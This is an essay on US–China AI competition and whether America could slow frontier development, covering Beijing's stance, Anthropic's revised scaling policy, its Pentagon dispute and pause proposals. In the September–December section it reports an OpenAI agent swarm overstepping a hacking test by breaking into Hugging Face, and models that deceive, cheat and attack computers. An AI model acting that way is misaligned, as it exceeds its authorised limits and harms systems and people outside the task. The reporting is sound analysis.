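### Would Beijing continue if America slowed?

The Chinese government has held AI companies back for reasons of its own. In 2023 it did so with content rules and security assessments. More recently it has pressed employers to slow job losses, according to Rapley (2026) in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*. Rapley thinks Beijing takes the dangers of AI more seriously than Washington in many respects. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six main risks of AI, including a risk to the security of the political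 regime. The Party's interest in staying in power therefore gives it a motive for caution that American companies do not have, though this is a motive to control AI and need not slow research.

Chinese officials have also built some of the institutions that international cooperation would need. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe the China AI Safety and Development Association, which AI researchers and policy specialists launched with government support in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. That July, Premier Li Qiang announced an action plan that called for "global solidarity" in making AI safe and controllable. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see a strong appetite for cooperation, including with the United States. However, this kind of diplomacy requires little of China and helps it present itself as the responsible power, and China could sincerely want common safety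 standards while still wanting to be ahead.

The most striking official warning came in a November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal. The article discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Two months earlier, VandeHei had written that China does not get worked up about "humanity-ending rogue AI", a claim that is now harder to maintain. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

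When Americans called for a slowdown in September 2026, Beijing refused, even while warning that AI threatened China's stability (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Rapley's explanation is that AI that improves itself without human direction does not seem imminent in China, so Chinese officials regard the danger as an American one and think Americans are welcome to slow down. But Chinese experts quoted by the Party newspaper Global Times said that the Americans who wanted to slow down and the ones who did not were both trying to contain China, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China Before It Closes* (2026).

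This refusal is the best direct evidence for the race argument's claim about Beijing. But it only shows how China responds when Americans ask it to slow down and the American government hasn't offered to do the same. China might respond differently if the United States actually stopped, or it might see a chance to take the lead. Both are plausible, and no American pause has yet tested either.

*Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces China's approach to AI back to Deng Xiaoping, who made science and technology the engine of national development after the disasters of Mao's rule. Most Chinese citizens have seen their lives improve enormously since then. A government with that history will almost certainly keep spreading AI through factories, hospitals and schools whatever Americans do. It is much less certain that it would also pay to push the frontier forward alone. The race argument depends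 on China doing so, but much of the evidence offered for this shows only that China would keep putting AI to use.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The most dangerous fiction* (2026) is the best-known statement of the opposite view. He calls it a fiction that the United States and China are already racing for a permanent advantage through AI, and he considers this story dangerous because it could become self-fulfilling. He does not claim that advanced AI is harmless, and in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that AI will at some point allow the leader to keep its advantage indefinitely.

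China's published plans and spending do not look like a sprint to superintelligence, but they also count against the idea that American talk easily starts one. In November 2024 a commission urged Congress to fund an AGI Manhattan Project, and in July 2025 the White House declared a race for "global dominance". Yet the five-year plan that Chinese planners finished in March 2026 still contained only one cautious phrase about AGI. Chinese leaders may have been slow to react, or they may not have believed that AGI was near enough to worry about. If disbelief has been holding them back, the warning in *Qiushi* could have an unwelcome effect, because an official who becomes convinced that AI could threaten humanity may also become convinced that it could defeat an army.

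### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have been wrong about a rival's determination before. In 1939 physicists who had fled Hitler had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the greatest living physicists, had stayed in Germany. But in 1942 German officials decided against an industrial-scale effort to build a bomb. Allied investigators found convincing evidence of this only in late 1944, in papers they captured at Strasbourg. By then the American project employed more than 100,000 people, and it continued. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned once he learned that there would be no German bomb, but almost no one else left for that reason.

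The missile gap was a less excusable mistake. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 partly on the claim that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had only a handful, far fewer than the United States. Khrushchev had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had produced some of the highest estimates. The United States went on to build about a thousand missiles of one type alone, and the Soviet Union later built enough to catch up.

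Rendall and colleagues similarly compare lobbying by the AI industry to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Chinese executives who announce plans for superintelligence may also resemble Khrushchev a little, since they have a reason to impress investors.

The comparison does not hold for ability, because Americans in 1960 were wrong about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, whereas anyone today can download a Chinese model and test it. The dispute about China is mainly over intentions, which makes the German bomb the closer parallel. That parallel does not clearly favour restraint either. The physicists of 1939 could not know what Germany would decide three years later, and wrongly assuming that it would not build a bomb could have been catastrophic. Their story is stronger evidence against the idea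 that a country can easily stop racing once it learns that its rival is not.

American officials have also underestimated rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, but American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date.

### What a secret programme would need

Public documents cannot rule out a secret programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. Chinese officials know that foreigners read their plans, and could leave out whatever they wanted to hide.

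Large AI projects leave traces. Rendall and colleagues note that AI does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Americans had stopped publishing on fission and suspected they were working on a bomb. Chinese laboratories still publish many of their methods and give away many of their models. If their best researchers suddenly stopped publishing, or if a huge data centre had no obvious customers, foreign governments would have reason to worry.

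A secret programme would also need chips from the same limited supply as everyone else. Estimates of Chinese chip production and imports therefore set a rough upper limit on its size, although smuggling raises that limit by an unknown amount. The limit is less useful if another route to AGI works, because a small team pursuing brain-inspired AI, or spies who stole a finished American model, might need few chips.

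Even an honest plan describes only what leaders wanted when they wrote it. Beijing defended its strict zero-Covid policy for almost three years, then dropped it within weeks in December 2022. It could change its mind about AGI just as fast, but building data centres and chip factories would take longer. Outsiders would therefore probably have months or longer to notice a crash programme, unless the government took over the compute that Chinese companies already have.

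### Russia

Russia has little chance of leading in AI, though Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will rule the world is still quoted as proof of authoritarian ambition. The state-controlled bank Sberbank and the internet company Yandex have built language models, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western export controls cut off legal supplies of advanced chips and many technology workers left the country. Späth thinks no state besides the United States and China can realistically secure independent access to everything advanced AI requires, however much it spends.

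Russia can still download free Chinese models, and it has an urgent reason to put AI into its weapons, which is to match Ukraine's. Späth describes Ukrainian drones that can lock on to a target and strike it after jamming has cut the link to the pilot. None of this requires frontier AI, so an American pause at the frontier would do little to stop it or speed it up. Russia would gain from such a pause mainly if China took the lead and shared the results.

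## January to August 2026: AI companies make their restraint depend on rivals

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "a slightly slower pace" would help society get AI right, and Amodei said he would prefer that too, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. But Amodei said he would not simply slow down, and The AI Daily Brief quotes him blaming "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace". Over the next few months, company leaders made most of what they said about restraint conditional on what rivals did. The rival was sometimes China and sometimes another American company.

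### What Amodei would forbid democracies

Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, from the same month, gives his fullest case for a democratic lead. He considers two reasons why a lead might not matter. The first is that nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei thinks powerful AI might defeat them, and he adds that it might manipulate the people who operate the weapons or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also thinks a country might take control of others through surveillance and propaganda alone, so there might never be a moment when a nuclear threat made sense. The second reason is that countries could defend themselves, for example by using drones against drones. He replies that only a country with comparably powerful AI could do this.

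That reply is a better argument for keeping level with China than for getting ahead. Amodei wants a lead, partly because self-improving AI could turn a small advantage into a permanent one. He also wants democracies to do more than defend themselves, as he did in his 2024 entente proposal. He would have their intelligence services use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read this would have trouble seeing an American lead as defensive.

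Amodei also sets limits for democracies. He would let them use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. He thinks fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy have legitimate uses, so he asks for great caution rather than a ban. His main worry about the weapons is that a handful of people could command an army of drones without needing anyone else to obey.

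American law may not forbid every use of AI that Amodei wants to rule out. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, but he thinks the government could probably record conversations in public places without violating it. Nobody could have sorted through so many recordings in the past, but AI could transcribe them all and work out which citizens were loyal. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, and thinks some large-scale uses of AI for surveillance and propaganda should count as crimes against humanity.

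### The dispute with the Pentagon

Critics of the race argument object that democratic governments may abuse AI too. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense soon tested this objection. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract, which some critics of Amodei's essay held against him, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. Anthropic barred the military from using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree.

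Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California granted it a temporary injunction. In The New York Times' *Why the Pentagon Wants to Destroy Anthropic* (2026), a former AI adviser to Trump's White House explained why he thought the conflict was so dangerous.

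The Pentagon's case had some merit. Officials said that they did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans, that the law already forbade it, and that a contractor should not decide how the armed forces use their tools. Unlike a democratic government, Anthropic's chief executive is not chosen by voters. But Amodei's example of public conversations shows why "any lawful purpose" might permit more surveillance than most voters expect.

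The dispute weakens the simple version of the race argument, that a democratic government can be trusted with powerful AI because it is democratic. Hegseth punished Anthropic for insisting on limits that he said the Pentagon had no plans to cross. But Anthropic was able to refuse the government publicly, take it to court and win a first ruling, which a Chinese company could hardly do against the Chinese army. So there is still a case for preferring a democratic lead, but it depends on courts and legislatures continuing to restrain the government. Amodei himself thinks such safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

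A company's red lines are also a weak safeguard if its competitors will take the work. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, although it said the agreement contained similar limits.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February, three days before Hegseth's deadline, Anthropic loosened a restraint it had placed on itself. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied the development of more capable models to stronger precautions. In the first version, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains.

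Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in the version that took effect in May 2025, still promised that if a model in training became too capable for the company's existing security, "we will pause training" until the security was good enough. The promise did not depend on what other companies did, with one exception in a footnote. If a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent precautions, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because its share of the added risk would be small.

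Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made that exception much more central. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay dangerous models, but only in certain situations. The most important promises cover "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

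| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| It has strong evidence that all relevant competitors are safe | To delay until it is at least as safe as they are |
| A competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To try hard to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
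| Competitors are close and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row follows from the others, though it isn't in Anthropic's list, and it describes what people who worry about a race usually have in mind. The condition in the second row is also hard to meet. If five relevant competitors each independently had an 80% chance of showing that they are safe, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%.

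Chinese laboratories would make this even harder. Anthropic reported in May that only three of China's 13 top AI laboratories had published any safety test results. If even one of the other ten were about to build a highly capable model, Anthropic could hardly claim to have strong evidence that all its competitors were safe.

Announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that it was high either.
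- The political climate had turned against regulation, and the government was concentrating on competitiveness and growth.
- No company could meet the strictest requirements alone. RAND had judged the highest level of security against theft "currently not possible", and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

In the policy itself, the company added that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. This is the race argument applied to companies instead of countries. The announcement does not mention China, and Anthropic's closest competitors are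 American, so the American government could have solved much of the problem by regulating them all.

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were worthless, and asked why any other company would make such a promise if even Anthropic could not keep one.

Anthropic could point to the old footnote, which had warned that it might relax its requirements because of a rival, but only if that rival was acting dangerously or was about to. The company gave up the unconditional promise but admitted in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer paused and careless ones pressed on, "has not yet arisen".

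In April Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, and said this had also been true in February. Anthropic (2026) records the clarification as a minor change. It is a fair answer to anyone who thought Anthropic had ruled out pausing, but it doesn't replace the old promise, because every company is free to pause. The promise was valuable because employees, competitors and governments could count on it before anyone knew how expensive a pause would be.

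The new conditions might still help if other companies adopted them. A careful company would then have a reason to publish good evidence of its safety, because its rivals would have to match it. But if every company waited for convincing evidence about the others, all of them could keep building dangerous models even though each would prefer to stop.

### Who would stop if everyone stopped

At Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause so that regulation and society could catch up. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), adding that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI approached. In February Amodei told The New York Times that he would favour slowing down together with China if each side could really verify what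 the other was doing.

Amodei's offer departs less from his January essay than it may seem to, because his doubts there about stopping authoritarian countries rested partly on the lack of any way to enforce a halt. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, asked what evidence would cause China to stop and how Amodei might find it. Clear proof that the most advanced systems were escaping human control might persuade China, but a laboratory might have to build such a system to get that proof. Amodei did think global restraint on biological weapons might be possible, since even dictators do not want terrorists to have them.

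By summer these offers had become more public. In June, Jack Clark and Marina Favaro of Anthropic argued for a global pause. According to Blogshop's *Anthropic Calls For Pause Of Global AI Development*, it would work only if several major companies in several countries, above all the United States and China, stopped at the same time under rules everyone could verify. In July, 1,134 people who work in AI, including the heads of leading companies, asked the US government for a way to slow AI development. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording, and SmarterX quotes him telling reporters that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

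"It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, as reported in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Others suspected that the big companies wanted rules that would keep smaller competitors out. Sinofsky is right that nobody was forcing these executives to continue, but a company that stopped alone would probably slow AI very little. It would mainly lose customers and researchers to its competitors.

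A better criticism is that the executives asked for more than they needed. Chinese competition is a good reason not to pause for years, but it does not explain why American companies could not agree to pause for a few weeks. By the common estimate in 2026, the best American models were about half a year ahead of the best Chinese ones. If the leading American companies had all paused for three months, they would probably still have been ahead at the end, even if no Chinese company had joined them. Such an agreement would need a way to keep the companies from cheating, and perhaps a law to protect them from antitrust suits, but it would not need Beijing's consent.

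Until recently, Andrew Hall, a Stanford professor who has advised Meta, thought a global pause was "totally non-credible". He still doubted that one could cover Chinese companies or open models, which anyone can download and run. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro push a global AI pause* reports that he suggested a narrower agreement to delay the release of new models to consumers without halting development. Outsiders could easily check compliance, because releases are public. But companies could keep building more powerful models for their own use, and rivals would know less about how far ahead those companies were.

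### Two versions of 2028

Anthropic's May 2026 paper *2028* describes two scenarios, and neither includes a pause. In the first, Washington has tightened its chip controls and stopped most distillation by Chinese companies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the gap is growing. Most of the world uses American AI, China's companies sell mainly to a few autocracies, and the lead gives democracies time to write the rules. Anthropic also expects the United States to have more leverage to get Beijing to cooperate on governing AI.

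In the second scenario, Washington has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and Chinese companies and the army have put them to use faster than their American counterparts. Chinese hackers have got further into critical infrastructure around the world. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centres in many poorer countries, which gives Beijing influence there.

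To bring about the first outcome, Anthropic asks for three kinds of policy:

1. Stop chip smuggling, restrict Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking tools.
2. Punish distillation, make clear that it is illegal, and let American laboratories share information about it with one another and the government.
3. Help American companies export AI hardware and models.

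The gap in the bad scenario is much the same as the one Anthropic saw in May 2026. The scenario is frightening because AI has become far more powerful by 2028 and China has used it better. Anthropic counts model quality, domestic adoption, sales abroad and political stability as separate fronts in the contest. Chip controls would help most with model quality and less with domestic adoption.

The company also argues that a neck-and-neck contest would harm safety by pushing companies to release models without proper testing and making governments reluctant to regulate. It cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which the DeepSeek model R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This is good evidence that a Chinese laboratory was less careful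 about misuse. It doesn't show that American companies would use a longer lead to be more careful, and they would still have competitors at home.

Anthropic believes talks about safety with Chinese experts would go best if America had a large lead. That could be true if the Chinese government gives way under pressure. But if it saw the first scenario approaching, it would expect to be shut out of most of the world's markets and to fall further behind every year. It might want a deal before that happened, or it might decide it had to race. Anthropic does not compare its two scenarios with a third, in which the two countries agree to limits while America's lead is still small.

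### The case against the race idea

Five days after Anthropic's paper appeared, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson published *The AI Race Isn't Real* in Lawfare. They agree with Anthropic that there is no finish line, but they think this makes being in front much less valuable, while Anthropic thinks it makes staying in front important. A country could make a military lead permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying its ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson write that politicians who mean this by winning should tell the public.

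They next argue that knowledge about AI leaks. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Llama, a family of models that Meta gives away. Meta then reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had made R1. A country that speeds up its AI development may therefore speed up its rival's too.

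They also doubt that being first brings lasting commercial dominance. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, which makes it hard to leave. AI models have little of this effect, and customers can switch to whichever is cheaper or better.

If Arbel and Tokson are right, America has less to gain from a lead. Losing one would also do less harm, because Chinese advances would leak too and American companies would catch up. A temporary pause would therefore look much less dangerous.

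But even a short lead can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, even by a few months, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. This is a serious objection to the idea that a temporary lead brings "only minimal rewards", but it concerns security and does not address the commercial argument.

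### Their own exceptions

Arbel and Tokson admit that some leads last, such as those in stealth aircraft and EUV lithography machines. Both technologies depend on factories, huge investment and skills learned on the job, which a rival can't copy from a published paper.

The lithography exception matters more than it first appears, because frontier AI runs on chips made with those machines. Arbel and Tokson reply that reasoning models shifted competition towards better algorithms, where Chinese laboratories could innovate. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to run many experiments. Anthropic probably has the stronger argument, since executives at leading Chinese laboratories complain that a shortage of compute holds them back.

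Arbel and Tokson accept that a lasting lead may come from chip design, lithography, data centres and electricity. This exception is a reason to control chipmaking equipment, but it doesn't support using the race argument to cancel safety tests, because America can keep EUV machines out of China and still test its own models.

Self-improving AI is the harder exception, since it might give the leader a permanent lead. Arbel and Tokson think this would require exponential growth. They doubt that would happen, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and because shortages of hardware and electricity would slow the leader down. They expect a competitor to catch up soon after its own AI starts to improve itself.

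If both countries' AI improves exponentially at the same rate, a country that is six months behind stays six months behind. The effect of that delay depends on how long capability takes to double.

| Time to double | Follower's capability, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 71% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 25% |
| 1 month | 1.6% |

If both countries' capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the follower never catches up, and if that growth is fast enough, an ordinary delay becomes an enormous disadvantage. If growth is faster than exponential, the follower's share keeps shrinking. If returns diminish, the two countries' capabilities become more alike, as Arbel and Tokson expect. So they are right about self-improving AI only if returns diminish fairly soon, which nobody can yet be sure of.

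They also argue that, whatever the growth rate, people do not know how to align a system much more capable than themselves, so racing to build one would be "collective suicide with extra steps". Someone who accepts this will most want to slow down when a lead would be worth most. Anthropic's February policy is partly consistent with this view, since the company promises to delay a highly capable model if the company is clearly ahead, but not if a rival is close behind.

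### The postponed order and the improvised freeze

In May 2026 Trump postponed an order on the oversight of AI. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), his administration had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines, because it did not want to stifle innovation in the race with China. The postponement fits that position, though fear of China may not have been the only reason. Privately, officials admitted they could not leave AI entirely alone.

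In June the administration used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, overnight, because it feared cyberattacks more than it feared slowing American companies down. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release, with no established rules to follow. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

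The China argument had helped to hold off general rules, but it did not prevent all restraint. Improvised restraint may well have set companies back more than general rules would have, because a company can't prepare for a sudden freeze as it can for a standard test. The freeze lasted two and a half weeks, about a tenth of a half-year lead, although it delayed the use of finished models more than research on new ones.

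Hassabis called the freeze "a bit of a wake-up call". In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he proposed an American-led body that would test all frontier models, "no matter their country of origin". Amodei had suggested an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator. Hassabis's proposal partly addresses the complaint that safety rules burden only American companies. The body could download and test China's open models without permission, but it would need Chinese cooperation to test closed ones. Anthropic reported in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping more of their best models closed.

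## September to December 2026: calls to slow down and the answers from Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to increase their models' capabilities more slowly, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, echoed him. Since roughly that summer, AI had been drastically speeding up AI research. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills.

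Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying those models for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study how those faults arise. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

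*We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government help.
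3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Earlier in the year, company leaders had mostly offered to stop if everyone else did. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its competitors did, and the second step does not depend on Beijing.

But Amodei set a limit on how far democracies can slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises that limit as the lead American companies hold over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If democracies slow by more than that, the Chinese projects could pull ahead. Amodei wrote that those projects would then run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies".

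### How far a six-month lead goes

Suppose America is six months ahead, and count full speed as 1. If the leader slows to speed s while the rival moves at speed r, the rival draws level after

T = 6 / (r − s) months

A leader at half speed would lose its lead to a full-speed rival in 12 months. If the rival depends partly on copying the leader, it slows down too, and at 80% of full speed it would need 20 months to catch up.

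| Leader's speed | Rival at 1.0 | Rival at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 20 months |
| 0.7 | 20 months | 60 months |
| 0.9 | 60 months | Never |

In the first column, the leader gives up six months of progress in total, whether quickly or slowly, before the rival catches up. Amodei wants an extra year or two, which a six-month lead would not give him if China keeps going at full speed. He would need a longer lead, a slower rival or an agreement. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would almost exactly match the time he wants.

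The leader can also give up more progress before losing its lead if the rival slows down too. If the leader moves at 0.5 of full speed and the rival at 0.8, the leader gives up ten months of progress before they are level, because the rival has given up four. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. *America First*, an essay on how American laboratories might coordinate, finds it very plausible that progress in open models elsewhere would slow as well, but calls this speculation. It adds that companies could delay releasing new capabilities without slowing their internal research nearly as much. That would protect the lead but do little to prevent accidents with unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face break-in.

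Nobody has measured the 0.8 figure, and the answer depends heavily on it. In Gan's model, where the follower makes most of its progress by copying, a leader that dropped to half speed would keep its lead, which would shrink from six months to about 4.6 months at the leader's new pace and then hold steady. But China might also see an opportunity and speed up. If it reached 1.2, it would catch a half-speed leader in less than nine months.

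In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that months of research are the wrong measure. He defines pacing as running research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute that laboratories spend on it, while companies continue to deploy AI. He puts America's advantage in compute at about nine to one. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast when their AI is equally capable.

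Those two figures imply that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. If so, an American laboratory that used only half of its compute would still be about 30% faster than its Chinese counterpart. A country can use the rest of its compute to run AI workers in the economy or the armed forces. Suppose China has one unit of compute and America has nine. If each used half a unit for research, China would have half a unit left for other uses and America would have 8.5, or 17 times as much.

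Parrack considers the possibility that China pools its compute while American companies cannot. Even then, if four American companies shared nine units equally, each would have more than twice as much as a project that used all of China's compute.

America's lead has shrunk since 2023 despite all this compute, which is a problem for Parrack's argument. He partly allows for this, calling the lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal or copy it overnight, and he wants to use some of the time gained by pacing to protect the laboratories from spies.

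He also argues that haste causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had already set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoided such problems, America might lose little speed overall. That is plausible for a modest slowdown, but it can't justify running at half speed for a year.

### Washington's answer

Two days after the executives spoke, Donald Trump told reporters at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). He called the people who wanted a slowdown a negative force. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reported that he also insisted on keeping the lead over China. His alternative to new rules was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings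 from tech leaders* (2026).

Trump's slogan implies that the race will have a final winner, which even Anthropic doubts. Without one, a country can slow down and still be in front. The useful question is then how much it can slow down without losing its lead, and the slogan doesn't help answer that.

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that America could not have a moratorium on AI without losing its edge over China, and that the companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold laboratories accountable for what they built, but also thought it important to stay ahead. Amodei had not proposed the moratorium that Johnson rejected. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and the limit he set was meant to keep China from getting ahead. In 2023, too, a politician had responded to a proposal for milder restraint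 as if it were a call for an American halt.

Trump softened his tone in early November, saying he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave America far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

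### Whether slowing down is a gift to China

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), published by the British website UnHerd, was the most direct attack from outside government. Leavy thinks a country can win in two ways, by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open model everyone else builds on. He argues Amodei's plan threatens both. The plan calls for inspectors inside laboratories, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, but nobody can withdraw an open model once millions of people have downloaded it. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded its Qwen models three billion times in six months.

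Leavy has a good point about open models, since a rule that made it hard for American companies to give models away would leave more of that market to Chinese companies. But China took this lead while American companies were going as fast as they could, so slowing down cannot have caused it. His two ways of winning also conflict, because a country that gives away its best models helps its rivals catch up in the race to superintelligence.

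Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he complains that Amodei never explains what the lead is in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals, and the best model in September may be second best in October. Bauschard argues that a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other. If China could attack American infrastructure with AI that American systems could neither detect nor stop, that would be a serious advantage in a way that a higher position on a leaderboard would not. A better model also doesn't supply the minerals, factories and trained engineers needed to build a fleet of drones.

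This makes Amodei's limit hard to apply. Companies can compare their models on tests, but a half-year lead on tests could coincide with a much longer lead in hacking and none in robotics. A government that did not know how far ahead it was in the capability that mattered might reasonably be more cautious about giving up any time, so the uncertainty does not clearly favour slowing down. Bauschard's question is a better reason for governments to measure particular dangerous capabilities than to ignore the lead.

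Bauschard also argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control when he writes about safety, but assuming that the same systems will obey the state that owns them when he writes about China. Amodei has a partial answer, because he expects Chinese projects to run alignment risks and also fears what happens if they succeed.

Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026) also raised the question of whether fears for human survival were overshadowing more immediate threats. Kyle Chan, one of the speakers, believes China is competing mainly on efficiency and adoption. If he is right, a cap on frontier research would do America little harm, because its companies could keep deploying the AI they already have.

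### Beijing's answer

Two days after the American executives' appeals, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI, and that everyone should promote AI's open and inclusive development (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Global Times).

The experts in Qi's article went further than Guo. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecoms industry, said American companies wanted everyone else to slow down because staying ahead was getting harder. "No company will actually slow down," he predicted. Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans assumed other countries would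 treat them the way Americans would treat others. These comments show how a Party newspaper wanted readers to see the proposal, but they are weaker evidence of what Chinese negotiators would accept.

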